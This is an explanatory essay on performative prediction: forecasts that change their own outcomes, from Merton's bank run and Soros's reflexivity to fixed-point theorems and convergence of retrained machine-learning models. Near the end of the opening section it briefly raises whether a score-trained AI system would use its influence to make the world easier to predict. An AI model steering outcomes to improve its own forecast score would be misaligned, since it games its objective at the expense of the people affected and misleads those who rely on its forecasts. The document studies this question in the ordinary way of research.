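# Forecasts that change their own outcomes, and how that influence depends on the forecast horizon

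## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

Publishing or using a forecast can change the probability of the outcome it predicts, because people act on it. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. Sociologists, economists and philosophers were studying it decades earlier under other names.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) told a parable, set in 1932, about a flourishing bank called the Last National. One Wednesday a rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens others into joining it, and by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent. Merton stipulated that the bank had been sound and would have lasted for years without the rumour, so his definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy begins with "a false definition of the situation", which provokes behaviour that makes the false belief true.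 Whoever started the rumour can then cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right from the start.

A traffic forecast can instead prevent the congestion it predicts. Los Angeles closed ten miles of the Interstate 405 freeway on two weekends. The freeway carries more than half a million vehicles on a typical summer weekend, and Access Magazine's *Carmageddon in LA* (2015) describes the expectation beforehand that traffic would back up for miles and spill onto local streets. Officials told drivers to stay away, and some warned of regional gridlock. After the first closure, the Los Angeles Times' *In ‘Carmageddon,’ some see road map for the future* reported clear streets and freeways, with significantly less traffic even far from the 405. The effect of the forecast is hard to separate from that of the officials' pleas, and some drivers may have stayed home out of civic pride. Knorr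 et al. (2014) describe an everyday version, in which drivers avoid a stretch of road reported as congested in a bulletin, and the stretch may clear while the detours jam.

A self-fulfilling forecast makes the outcome it predicts more likely, and a self-defeating forecast makes it less likely. Merton called the second kind a "suicidal prophecy" and discussed it only in a footnote. Both definitions are about probability, so a self-fulfilling forecast can still turn out wrong. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail might raise its chance of failing from 5 to 20 per cent, and the bank might still survive.

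### From the published number to the outcome

Suppose a traffic service calculates that 50,000 cars will cross a bridge on Saturday if it publishes no forecast. That figure is a correct private prediction as long as the service keeps it to itself. Publishing it makes it a public prediction, and some drivers who read it change their plans. Suppose turnout is 60,000 minus half the announced number, so that one driver stays home for every two cars announced. If the service announces 50,000, only 35,000 cars will come.

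That rule, which gives the outcome for each forecast the service might publish, is called the response function. Here it is R(x) = 60,000 − x/2, where x is the published forecast. The service can still publish a correct number, because if it announces 40,000, then 40,000 cars come. If it had kept its forecast private, 40,000 would have been a poor prediction, because people would not have reacted to it. A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point, and in the 1950s economists took up the question of whether one always exists.

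Influence is how much the outcome changes when the published forecast changes by one unit. Here it is minus one half, the slope of the response function, so each extra car in the announcement reduces traffic on the bridge by half a car. For Merton's bank the slope is positive, since a gloomier forecast makes failure more likely. The forecast horizon is the time between when a forecast is made and the outcome it concerns, so a forecast the service makes on Thursday for Saturday has a horizon of two days.

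### How a forecast acts

A forecast can change its outcome only if a person or machine uses it. King and Mertens (2023) make this central to their account in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, where people must find a prediction credible enough to use and the thing predicted must be sensitive to that use. This can happen in several overlapping ways.

A forecast can change an outcome by informing one decision-maker. King and Mertens give the example of a patient in a coma for whom neurological tests predict a poor outcome. The doctors withdraw life support because of the prognosis, and the patient dies, so the prognosis comes true. This can happen without anyone making a mistake or wishing for the death, and no one will find out whether the patient would have recovered.

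A forecast can also coordinate the expectations of many people, none of whom decides the outcome alone. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes a bank run this way. One depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws. A second sees this, comes to believe the same, and withdraws too, which gives a third even more reason to do so. Each may be acting sensibly, because withdrawing from a sound bank costs little, while staying in a failing one can cost a depositor everything. Coordination can also make a forecast fail. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes an example from the philosopher Roger Buck, in which an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. So many growers believe the forecast and switch to other crops that the glut never happens.

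Sometimes the response to a forecast is automatic. A low credit score predicts default, so a lender's software may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. No person has to form a belief about the applicant for this to happen.

Lastly, a forecast can change how others treat the person it is about. In the 1960s the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave the pupils of an elementary school a test and told teachers that it had identified children who were about to "bloom" intellectually. In fact the researchers had picked these children, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later those children had gained more on an IQ test than the rest. Later work supports a modest effect. Biggs cites a pooled analysis of such experiments in which, under the most favourable conditions, pupils whose teachers had been led to expect more of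 them scored about a third of a standard deviation higher, and 63 per cent of them beat the median of the comparison group.

The same forecast can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, depending on what people do with it. King and Mertens imagine police captains who each receive daily predictions of crime "hotspots" from the same software, which has a bug that makes its output essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the hotspots. More officers record more crime there, so the predictions look good. Another captain rotates officers through the hotspots without changing how heavily anyone patrols them, and finds that the predictions are worthless. A third sends officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, so they record little crime there and the predictions look worse than random guesses.

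In the first precinct, the extra patrols changed how much crime the police recorded, but they may not have changed how much took place. A forecast can therefore influence its own score by changing either the event or its measurement, and changing the measurement is enough if the forecast is scored against it. If the patrols had deterred offenders and someone had measured crime independently, the same deployment would have made the hotspot forecasts self-defeating.

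By contrast, a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow sends people out with umbrellas and may cause a cricket match to be cancelled, but it has almost no effect on the rain. Merton similarly noted that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. He concluded that forecasts change their own outcomes only in human affairs, which is nearly right, but forecasts of physical events can sometimes do so too. Harel imagines a physicist who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, and an engineer who, on hearing this, invents a way to stop it. The effect depends on whether anyone who hears the forecast can do something about its subject, and for now hardly anyone can do anything about tomorrow's rain.

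### Scoring a forecast

Weather forecasting also supplied the most common way of grading probabilities. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

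The attraction of the Brier score is that it rewards honesty. Take a forecaster who believes that rain has probability *p* and who reports *r*. The score it should expect, on average, is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term penalises reporting a probability other than the one the forecaster believes, and it is zero when *r* equals *p*. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70 per cent expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70 per cent, and a worse score of 0.25 if it exaggerates to 90 per cent. A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster does best by reporting its true belief.

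But the argument assumes that the report does not affect *p*. That is a safe assumption for rain. For the bank, *p* depends on *r*, so the forecaster can influence the second term, and honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to give the best expected score.

### Coming true and being self-fulfilling

A prediction can come true after people act on it, but for unrelated reasons. For example, if depositors withdraw their money because they hear a bank will fail, and it does, the bank may have already been insolvent. In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers of science writing about "reflexive predictions" argued over how to distinguish such cases from those in which people's actions made the prediction come true.

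Buck's 1963 paper, as Harel reports it, set four conditions for a prediction to count as reflexive. First, its truth value would have been different if it had stayed private (or, for a private prediction, if someone had published it). Second, the people concerned would not have held the beliefs they acted on without its publication. Third, they believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done. Fourth, something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected. Grünbaum's *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963) endorsed the tacit contrast in this last condition between normal and disturbed circumstances. The fourth condition looks the hardest to defend, because a forecast whose effect everyone expected would fail it, however large the effect.

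In 1973 George Romanos offered a looser test, under which a prediction is reflexive if the way its author formulated and spread it helped make it true or false. Harel thinks this test is too broad and gives a good counterexample. A scholar predicts how many papers will appear in a group of journals, and the prediction would have been one too high. The scholar then publishes it as a paper in one of those journals, which adds one to the count and makes the prediction true, although nobody believed it or reacted to it. Harel's own definition therefore requires that people believe the prediction and that their reaction to this belief be enough to change the result.

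Harel also wants to avoid asking what would have happened otherwise, because nobody can observe it. Harel proposes checking instead whether the theory predicted well before people believed it and badly afterwards. This seems a poor substitute, since many other things may change between the two dates. Being unable to observe the alternative is also less of an obstacle than Harel suggests. Nobody can know how one pupil would have done without the teacher's high expectations, but random assignment gives an estimate for a group, which is the method Rosenthal and Jacobson used. Biggs includes the counterfactual in the definition, so that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Biggs also requires at least some of those involved to mistake the order of cause and effect, thinking their belief reflected a fact that it helped to create.

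King and Mertens's shortest definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is "a prediction with its outcome realized due to how ...". This is probably the most useful of these definitions, because it separates cases that the others treat as the same. Suppose a teacher hears that a pupil will succeed and sets harder exercises, and the pupil succeeds because of them. If the pupil would otherwise have failed, the prophecy was "transformative". If the pupil would otherwise have found some other motivation and succeeded anyway, it was merely "operative". Suppose instead that the teacher was ready to mark generously, but the pupil's essay was so good that it did not need generous marking. The prediction would have secured the result but did not produce it, so King and Mertens do not count it as self-fulfilling.

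This definition differs from the idea of influence in the case of an operative prophecy, which brings about its own truth but may have no influence, because the outcome would have been the same without it. The philosophers' definition is the right one for asking who or what caused a result, while the response function is better suited to asking what a forecaster can gain by choosing one number over another.

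Merton's pure case, in which a rumour destroys a thoroughly sound bank, was very rare in real bank runs. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) uses contemporary newspapers to identify 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. The economists' summary, *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), reports that a bank that suffered a run had a 38 per cent chance of failing, against 0.85 per cent for any bank in an ordinary year. Among the weakest tenth of banks the figure was 63 per cent, while the strongest tenth essentially never failed. Many of the depositors who predicted collapse were therefore recognising a bank's weakness at least as much as they were causing its failure. The rumours were still not harmless, since strong banks survived by borrowing cash, putting on shows of strength and suspending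 withdrawals, and a run may well have finished off some weak banks that would otherwise have stayed open.

It can be very hard to tell from the track record alone which of these happened. As King and Mertens point out, a forecast that fulfils itself produces no error. A forecaster who influenced the outcome can therefore look just like one who only foresaw it.

Three disputes follow from this. The first is whether a public forecast can be right, except by luck, when its audience will react to whatever number the forecaster publishes. The second is how a forecast's influence depends on its horizon. A grower can switch crops after hearing a wheat forecast before sowing but not at harvest, which suggests that influence grows with the horizon. However, a longer horizon also gives other causes more time to outweigh the forecast's effect. The third is whether a forecaster whose pay depends on its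 score, or an AI system that developers train on such a score, will use whatever influence it has to make the world easier to predict.

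## The view that feedback defeats social forecasting

In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern published a book concluding that economic forecasting was impossible in principle with the tools of economic theory and statistics (quoted in Antholz, 2006, *Geschichte der quantitativen Konjunkturprognose-Evaluation in Deutschland*). Some of his reasons had nothing to do with feedback and would apply even to a forecast kept secret. As Leonard (2010) recounts in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, Morgenstern thought that economic data were too few and too mixed for statistical induction, and that the mechanisms behind the business cycle were too irregular to yield more than loose laws.

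His other argument applies only to forecasts that people hear. Consumers and firms who hear an economist's prediction change the plans on which it was based. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) notes that Morgenstern had in mind forecasts with authority and reach, since people don't react to forecasts they don't believe. More people therefore react to a forecaster with a better reputation, which makes the original calculation less reliable. Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, quotes Morgenstern's claim that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

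Morgenstern thought that a forecaster who allowed for people's reaction to the forecast would only move the problem back a step. His example was Sherlock Holmes, who takes a train from London to Dover with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. If Holmes expects Moriarty to be waiting at Dover, he should get off at the stop before. But Moriarty can work that out and go there instead, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. If a forecaster announced which station Holmes would choose, Holmes would have a reason to choose the other one. Morgenstern thought the problem was much worse in an economy, where far more than two people are guessing about each other.

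Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann later solved his example in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They gave each man a probability for each station, with Holmes getting off early 60 per cent of the time. Moriarty gains nothing by learning that figure, so Holmes has no reason to change it if someone publishes it. A forecast that would fail if it named one station can therefore stay correct if it gives a probability.

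The 1928 argument shows that a forecast that would have been right if kept private will usually be wrong once it is published. It does not show that every number the forecaster might announce is wrong. Economists pointed this out in 1954, using the kind of fixed point that the traffic service found at 40,000 cars. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. The public's reaction can also push the outcome toward the forecast. Dominquez, in *Forecasting the Depression*, repeats a story about the Harvard Economic Service, whose methods Morgenstern had attacked. In the summer of 1929, the service's charts pointed to a sharp downturn. The Harvard professor W. L. Crum saw no cause for one in current business, and feared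 that a pessimistic forecast from so influential a service could do harm by making itself come true.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper covered both possibilities with one term, the "Oedipus effect", meaning the influence of a prediction on the predicted event. The name comes from the Greek story in which an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father. The father abandons the infant because of the prophecy, so the two later meet as strangers. One of Popper's examples is a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Traders who believe it sell on the third day, and the fall comes early. Ludwig von Mises similarly argued in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that announcing the date of a crash brings the end of the boom forward. Such forecasts get the direction right but the date wrong, and they may have caused the fall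 themselves. Popper was setting out the case of opponents who thought exact social prediction impossible. He did not conclude that social science was hopeless, and he thought natural and social scientists should use the same methods.

Germany offers a rough test, because institutes there kept publishing forecasts during the decades when Morgenstern's verdict shaped economic thinking. By Antholz's account, the first journal article to compare those forecasts with actual results appeared only in 1967. For that year the institutes had predicted growth of 2 to 3.5 per cent, but output fell by 0.5 per cent. One later study put the average error of their joint forecast at 2.15 percentage points for 1968 to 1975. Another found an average error of about one point for 1976 to 1984, though Antholz complains that it made the record look better by starting after the worst years. The record is mediocre,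 but it hardly suggests that the forecasts were doomed to fail. The large errors came when the economy turned, which is when any method that extends a trend would go wrong. However, none of these studies separates the effect of publication from ordinary error, so the forecasts may have done tolerably well because few people acted on them.

### Soros's reflexivity

The investor George Soros, who studied under Popper at the London School of Economics, turned the Oedipus effect into a theory of markets. His fullest short statement of it is *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (Soros, 2014), an essay for the *Journal of Economic Methodology*. The essay starts from two propositions. The first, fallibility, is that people's views of a situation they take part in never match it perfectly. They may know individual facts, but their overall picture is biased, inconsistent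 or both. The second, reflexivity, is that these imperfect views change the situation, because people act on them.

Soros says thinking has two functions. The cognitive function is trying to understand the world, so causation runs from the world to the mind, and the manipulative function is trying to change the world to one's advantage, so causation runs from the mind to the world. Someone who judges that it is raining uses only the cognitive function, and the truth of the judgement depends only on the weather. Someone who says "I love you" uses both. The other person's response may change the speaker's feelings, and so whether the statement is true. When both functions operate at once, the facts are no longer an independent test of the belief, because the belief helped to produce them.

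In *The Alchemy of Finance*, his first book, Soros wrote this as a pair of equations. The participants' view *y* depends on the situation *x*, and the situation depends on the view:

y = f(x) and x = g(y), so that x = g(f(x)).

He took the circle to mean that neither quantity has an independent cause and that both keep changing without reaching an equilibrium. The economist Robert Solow objected to his handling of independent variables. The New York Review of Books compared this charge to accusing a carpenter of not knowing how to use a chisel, but allowed that Solow had a point. Two quantities that depend on each other can be written as two equations in two unknowns, which often have a solution. The forecast for the bridge has the same circular form, and its solution is 40,000 cars.

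So circularity alone does not make an outcome indeterminate. Soros's conclusion also depends on fallibility, which he says comes first. Two people who face the same facts may form different views, and either may later change how they form them, so *f* is not a fixed rule that a forecaster could learn and then solve for. He classes the result as what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where nobody knows the probabilities, rather than risk, where they are known. This seems to be the best form of the pessimists' case. Morgenstern's chain of guesses and counter-guesses can end at a fixed point if people react by a rule that the forecaster knows. Soros's forecaster has no such rule, and could allow for exactly the reaction people had last time and still fail, because they may react differently next time.

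Feedback can also move beliefs away from an existing solution. Suppose a building is worth 100 when everyone expects it to be, and each extra unit of expected value adds *s* units to its actual value because banks lend more against it. If *s* is 0.5, an expectation of 110 produces a value of 105. People then expect 105, the value becomes 102.5, and both converge on 100. Soros calls this negative feedback. If *s* is 1.2, an expectation of 110 produces a value of 112, an expectation of 112 then produces 114.4, and both move further from 100 at every step. This is positive feedback. 100 is a fixed point in both cases, but when *s* is 1.2, people's expectations are correct only if they start there.

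### A boom and a bust

Soros argues that every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. One of his examples is the American conglomerate boom of the late 1960s, in which companies used highly valued shares to buy other companies. Suppose a company has a million shares and earns $1 million a year, or $1 a share. Investors expect fast growth and pay 30 times earnings, so each share costs $30. The company then buys another business that also earns $1 million but sells for only 10 times earnings, and pays the $10 million price by issuing 333,333 new shares. Combined earnings are $2 million on 1.33 million shares, or $1.50 a share. Earnings per share have risen by half although neither business has improved. If investors mistake this for business growth and still pay 30 times earnings, the share price rises to $45.

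In Soros's account, a boom begins when earnings are improving but few investors have noticed. Once they notice, their buying reinforces the trend, in this example by raising the price of the shares the company uses to make its next purchase. If the price holds up through a setback, investors become more confident, and later disappointments no longer shake them. They then come to expect more than the company can deliver. To raise earnings per share by another 50%, it would have to buy a business twice as large as the last one. Investors eventually recognise the misconception, but for a time many keep taking part in the boom without believing in it. Finally the trend turns. If investors decide to pay 10 times earnings, the $45 share falls to $15, and the company can no longer raise its earnings by issuing shares. Busts tend to be faster than booms because people who bought with borrowed money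 have to sell.

Anyone who bet against the conglomerate early on was right about the original business but lost money. The optimists' forecast of rising earnings came true for a time because they believed it.

Soros regards lending against property as the simplest case. Lenders treat the value of the collateral as independent of how much they lend, but easy credit raises property prices and reduces defaults, which makes the loans look safer and encourages more lending. He saw the same mistake in bank lending to countries such as Brazil in the 1970s. Banks judged whether a country could repay by ratios such as debt to national income, and the loans themselves improved those ratios. The banks' measure of creditworthiness, which was very close to a published forecast, helped produce its own supporting evidence until American interest rates rose and the bubble burst in 1982.

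### Option prices before and after 1987

Soros's cases are narratives, and it is hard to know how the same markets would have behaved if investors had believed something else. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had better data for his study of the Black-Scholes formula, which gives a theoretical price for an option, the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. All the formula's inputs are easy to look up except the share's volatility (how much its price is likely to move). Traders can use the formula to work backwards from an option's market price to the volatility it implies. If the formula fits the market, options on the same share with the same expiry date should all imply the same volatility, whatever their set price.

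The formula appeared in 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened, and at first it fitted market prices badly. MacKenzie reports gaps of up to 30 or 40 per cent between market and theoretical prices in the exchange's early months. Fischer Black, one of the formula's inventors, sold traders sheets of calculated prices. Traders bought options priced below the sheets and sold those priced above, which pushed market prices towards the calculated ones. From about 1976 until the summer of 1987, the typical gap was only a few per cent. Over the same years, exchanges and regulators also made borrowing and trading cheaper, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic.

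The formula stopped fitting prices so well after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent. The finance researchers Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein later calculated that, under the formula's assumptions, that day's fall in stock index futures had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Since then, options that pay out in a crash have cost more than the formula implies, and the implied volatilities of index options have no longer been equal. MacKenzie suspects that the use of option theory contributed to this. Many large investors had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy derived from the theory, in which they sold index futures automatically as the market fell, and their selling deepened the fall. He calls it counterperformativity when people's use of a model makes the world less like the model.

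MacKenzie's evidence for the first phase looks stronger than his evidence for the second. The model's close fit to option prices did not last, which would be odd if traders in the 1970s had merely been discovering the right price. It is less certain how much portfolio insurance was to blame for the crash, since share prices also crashed in countries where hardly anyone used it. Either way, the case counts against a general rule that feedback defeats prediction, because for about a decade feedback turned a mediocre model of option prices into a very good one.

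### Measuring feedback between trades

Some physicists have tried to put a number on market reflexivity. In 2012 Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette took price changes in a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, from 1998 to 2010, and fitted a model first used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In this model, called a Hawkes process, some price changes come from outside at a background rate μ, and every price change temporarily raises the chance of more. The average number that each one triggers directly is the branching ratio, *n*. When *n* is below 1, price changes arrive at an average rate of

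μ / (1 − n),

and *n* is also the share of them that earlier changes triggered. With three outside events a minute and *n* = 0.7, for example, there are ten price changes a minute, and seven of these are responses to other price changes. At *n* = 1 the activity would sustain itself without any news.

Filimonov and Sornette estimated that outside information accounted for 70 per cent of price changes in 1998 and less than 30 per cent from 2007, which implied that *n* had risen from about 0.3 to above 0.7. In 2013 Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud analysed the same contract and found *n* close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011, with no upward trend. The results differed largely because Filimonov and Sornette had used short windows of data and assumed that the effect of a price change dies away quickly. Hardiman and colleagues let the effect fade over as much as several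 days, so they counted many more delayed responses. They thought that the speed of the reactions had changed, rather than *n*.

Filimonov and Sornette replied that this method can produce a ratio near 1 even when the true ratio is lower. If trading is busier at some hours for outside reasons, a model with a constant background rate wrongly attributes the extra trades to earlier trades. In 2019 Spencer Wheatley, Alexander Wehrli and Sornette let the background rate vary and firmly rejected a ratio of 1. So a good deal of short-term trading is probably a response to other trading, but the estimated share depends on how the modeller separates those responses from trades that cluster for outside reasons.

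These studies do not measure the effect of forecasts. A trading program that sells because the price has just dropped raises *n* even if nobody has made a forecast. If a central bank's gloomy forecast sets off a wave of selling, the model should count the first sales as outside events, since no earlier trade caused them. A market could therefore have a high branching ratio even if forecasts had no effect on its traders.

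### Whether reflexivity adds anything

Economists' answer to Soros was that they had already dealt with feedback in the 1970s. Under rational expectations, people's forecasts must be right on average, given what they know, even when the forecasts themselves affect the outcome. The model therefore already includes feedback. Robert Lucas's 1976 critique used the same idea against economists who predicted a policy's effects from past data. Patomäki, in *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, gives the standard example. Past data suggested that governments could lower unemployment by raising inflation, but if a government raises inflation permanently, firms come to expect it and the benefit disappears. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats Morgenstern's problem as central to Lucas's critique.

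Rational expectations theory supposes that people converge on a single correct set of expectations and that their errors are random. Soros replies that this is an extreme case of negative feedback, unlikely to occur in practice. He also complains that behavioural economists study how people misprice assets but neglect how the wrong prices then alter the companies and borrowers behind them. Some academics agree with at least part of this. Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, argue that existing models exclude by assumption the kind of fallibility Soros means. Davis (2013), in *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world*, credits him with an analytical advance in linking his two functions by a pair of feedback loops. Patomäki thinks Lucas's own solution is utterly implausible because it rules out fallibility, but adds that how far expectations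 shift should be examined case by case. That seems right, and it applies to Soros too, since he has good reason to doubt that expectations always settle but no rule for telling when they will not.

Soros accepts that negative feedback may stop a boom at any stage, and that his model can identify trends but not when they will reverse. So the theory is consistent with a boom that continues, one that fizzles out and one that crashes. He concedes that by Popper's standards his theory is pseudo-scientific, and says the same of its rival, the efficient market hypothesis. He defends his theory on practical grounds. He forms a conjecture, compares it with the market price, bets on the difference and takes a loss if he is wrong. He cites his investment record as evidence that this works, along with his claim to have anticipated the crisis of 2008.

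Soros's investment record is weak evidence for a theory, since skill or luck could explain it just as well. At most, it shows that someone can sometimes forecast a reflexive market profitably, which counts against the view that feedback makes such forecasts impossible. But Soros made his money by trading on his forecasts, and did not need them to stay accurate once published. His record is therefore little evidence on Morgenstern's question, which was about forecasts that everyone hears.

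He has also softened his view of how different the social world is from the natural world. In the essay, he proposes that social scientists should use different methods from natural scientists because only social scientists study subjects that think. In a postscript, he says Beinhocker (2013) and a workshop persuaded him that there is a spectrum, and that his proposal could do more harm than good in the long run.

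### The market oracle

In April 2026 the legal scholar Saul Levmore discussed a case much closer to Morgenstern's, in which the whole market follows one forecaster, such as the investor Warren Buffett. When Buffett buys a share, others copy him and the price rises, so at first his judgement fulfils itself. Levmore argues that a warning from Buffett could defeat itself. Suppose he announces that private equity, the business of buying and improving companies that do not trade on the stock market, is overvalued. Investors withdraw, and the firms have less money to spend. If the firms can rank their targets reasonably well, they drop the worst ones, and the average return rises.

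Suppose, for illustration, that ten equally expensive targets have returns of 20, 18, 16 per cent and so on down to 2. Buying all ten earns 11 per cent on average. If Buffett's warning drives away half the money, the firms buy only the best five and earn 16 per cent on average. Buffett then looks like a poor judge of private equity, although his warning may have been correct when he gave it.

The mechanism is plausible, but it works only if the oracle moves a large share of the money and the firms can tell their best targets from their worst. The warning is also self-fulfilling at first, since existing stakes in private equity lose value as investors leave, and the higher returns come only later. Levmore doubts that anyone could confirm the effect in the data, because so much else affects returns. He also thinks it requires investors who are rational but not too rational. Those who had seen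 it happen a few times would race to sell on the warning and then to buy back in, and he expects that both the oracle and the market would eventually get things right.

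## The view that a forecast can account for its own effect

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to Morgenstern's argument in a paper about prices, and the social scientist Herbert Simon did so in a paper about elections. They accepted that people react to forecasts, and asked whether a forecaster who knows how people will react can choose a forecast that the reaction makes correct. They proved that such a forecast exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and the response function is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

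The proof is short when the forecast is a single number. Suppose a pollster forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and the actual share changes with the forecast but never jumps. If the pollster announces 0 per cent, the actual share can't be lower than the forecast, and if the pollster announces 100 per cent, it can't be higher. As the announcement rises from 0 to 100, the outcome starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it, so the two must be equal at some point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this with a pencil and a square. A line drawn from the left side to the right side without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. For forecasts of several numbers, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology.

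Simon considered bandwagon voters, who move towards the candidate the forecast puts ahead, and underdog voters, who move towards the one it puts behind. Suppose candidate A would win 54 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and a forecast of 50 per cent would change no one's mind. If there are more underdog voters, A might lose half a point for every point the forecast is above 50. If a pollster then publishes 54, A gets 52, and the correct forecast is about 52.7. If there are more bandwagon voters, A might gain half a point for every such point. Publishing 54 then gives A 56, and the correct forecast is 58. As with the bridge, the correct public forecast differs from the private one.

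The proof fails if a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump. Suppose A's supporters become complacent whenever a forecast puts A ahead, so that A gets 48 per cent after any forecast above 50 and 52 per cent after any other. Then no forecast is correct. Morgenstern's example of Holmes has the same difficulty, because Holmes can only get off at one station or the other. A large electorate is more likely to respond smoothly than one man, since different voters change their minds at different forecast levels.

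The theorem gives the pollster no way to find the correct forecast without knowing the response function, which describes how voters react to the published forecast. A pollster who misjudges that reaction will solve the wrong equation and publish the result.

### When several forecasts are correct

A continuous response function has at least one fixed point, but it may have several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run. Readers use this figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes *p*, the probability of a run becomes

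f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of these is a correct forecast. The actual probability will be lower than the figure the newspaper publishes if that figure is between 0.1 and 0.6, and higher if it is between 0.6 and 0.9.

Now suppose that the newspaper keeps revising its forecast. It publishes a figure, works out the probability that results, publishes that instead, and so on. The published figure then changes as follows:

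| Revisions | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.900 |

Both sequences end at a correct forecast, but a run is nine times as likely at the end of one as at the end of the other. The newspaper could reach either forecast by correcting its errors in good faith, depending only on whether its first figure was above or below 0.6.

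A forecast of 0.6 is also correct, but revising a forecast that starts above or below it never leads there. The newspaper's influence, which is the slope of the response function, is about 1.2 at 0.6, so revision moves the forecast further away, as it did for the overvalued building in the discussion of Soros. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so revision moves nearby forecasts closer to 0.1 or 0.9. Three published forecasts can therefore be right in this case, although Morgenstern feared that none could be. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one with which the bank will probably survive.

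### Retraining a model on data it has changed

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in 2020, when Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced the framework of performative prediction. The economists of 1954 had considered one central forecast for everyone, whereas a bank's credit model makes a separate prediction for each applicant from data such as income and payment history. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe two ways such a model can change its own data. Higher interest rates can affect default, as mentioned earlier, and applicants may change their payment patterns to look safer, so that these patterns no longer indicate the same risk as they did in the bank's old records.

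In this framework the distribution map takes the place of the response function. For each model the bank might use, the map gives the distribution of the resulting data. The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to a change of model. If the parameters of two models (the numbers that training adjusts) differ by one unit, the resulting data differ by at most ε units. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other.

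Suppose the bank uses a model, collects the resulting data, finds the parameters that fit those data best, and then uses the new model. It repeats this many times. If retraining no longer changes the model, the model is performatively stable, which means that it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. The main theorem of the 2020 work, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, guarantees that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if

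ε < γ / β.

Here γ, the strong convexity of the error, measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. Smoothness, β, measures how much a change in a data point can change the error's slope. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

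For a forecaster who publishes one number and minimises squared error, γ equals β, so the influence must be less than one in size. The bridge forecast meets this condition because its influence is minus one half. If the traffic service first announces 50,000 cars and then uses each Saturday's turnout as its next forecast, its next forecasts will be 35,000, 42,500, 38,750 and 40,625, approaching 40,000.

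Retraining is no longer certain to converge if any of the three assumptions fails. If the forecast has too much influence, retraining overshoots. Suppose turnout is 88,000 minus 1.2 times the forecast. A forecast of 40,000 is still correct, but a service that starts at 41,000 will next publish 38,800, then 41,440, then 38,272, moving further from 40,000 each time.

Strong convexity matters because a slight change in the data can move the best parameters a long way if the error has no curvature. For example, a forecaster who minimises the absolute error on a yes-or-no event should announce 1 if the event's probability is above one half and 0 if it is below. Suppose the probability is 0.51 after an announcement of 0, and 0.49 after an announcement of 1. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 for ever, although the forecast changes the event's probability by only 0.02. Smoothness prevents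 a tiny change in one applicant's record from abruptly changing the slope of the error and so moving the best parameters a long way.

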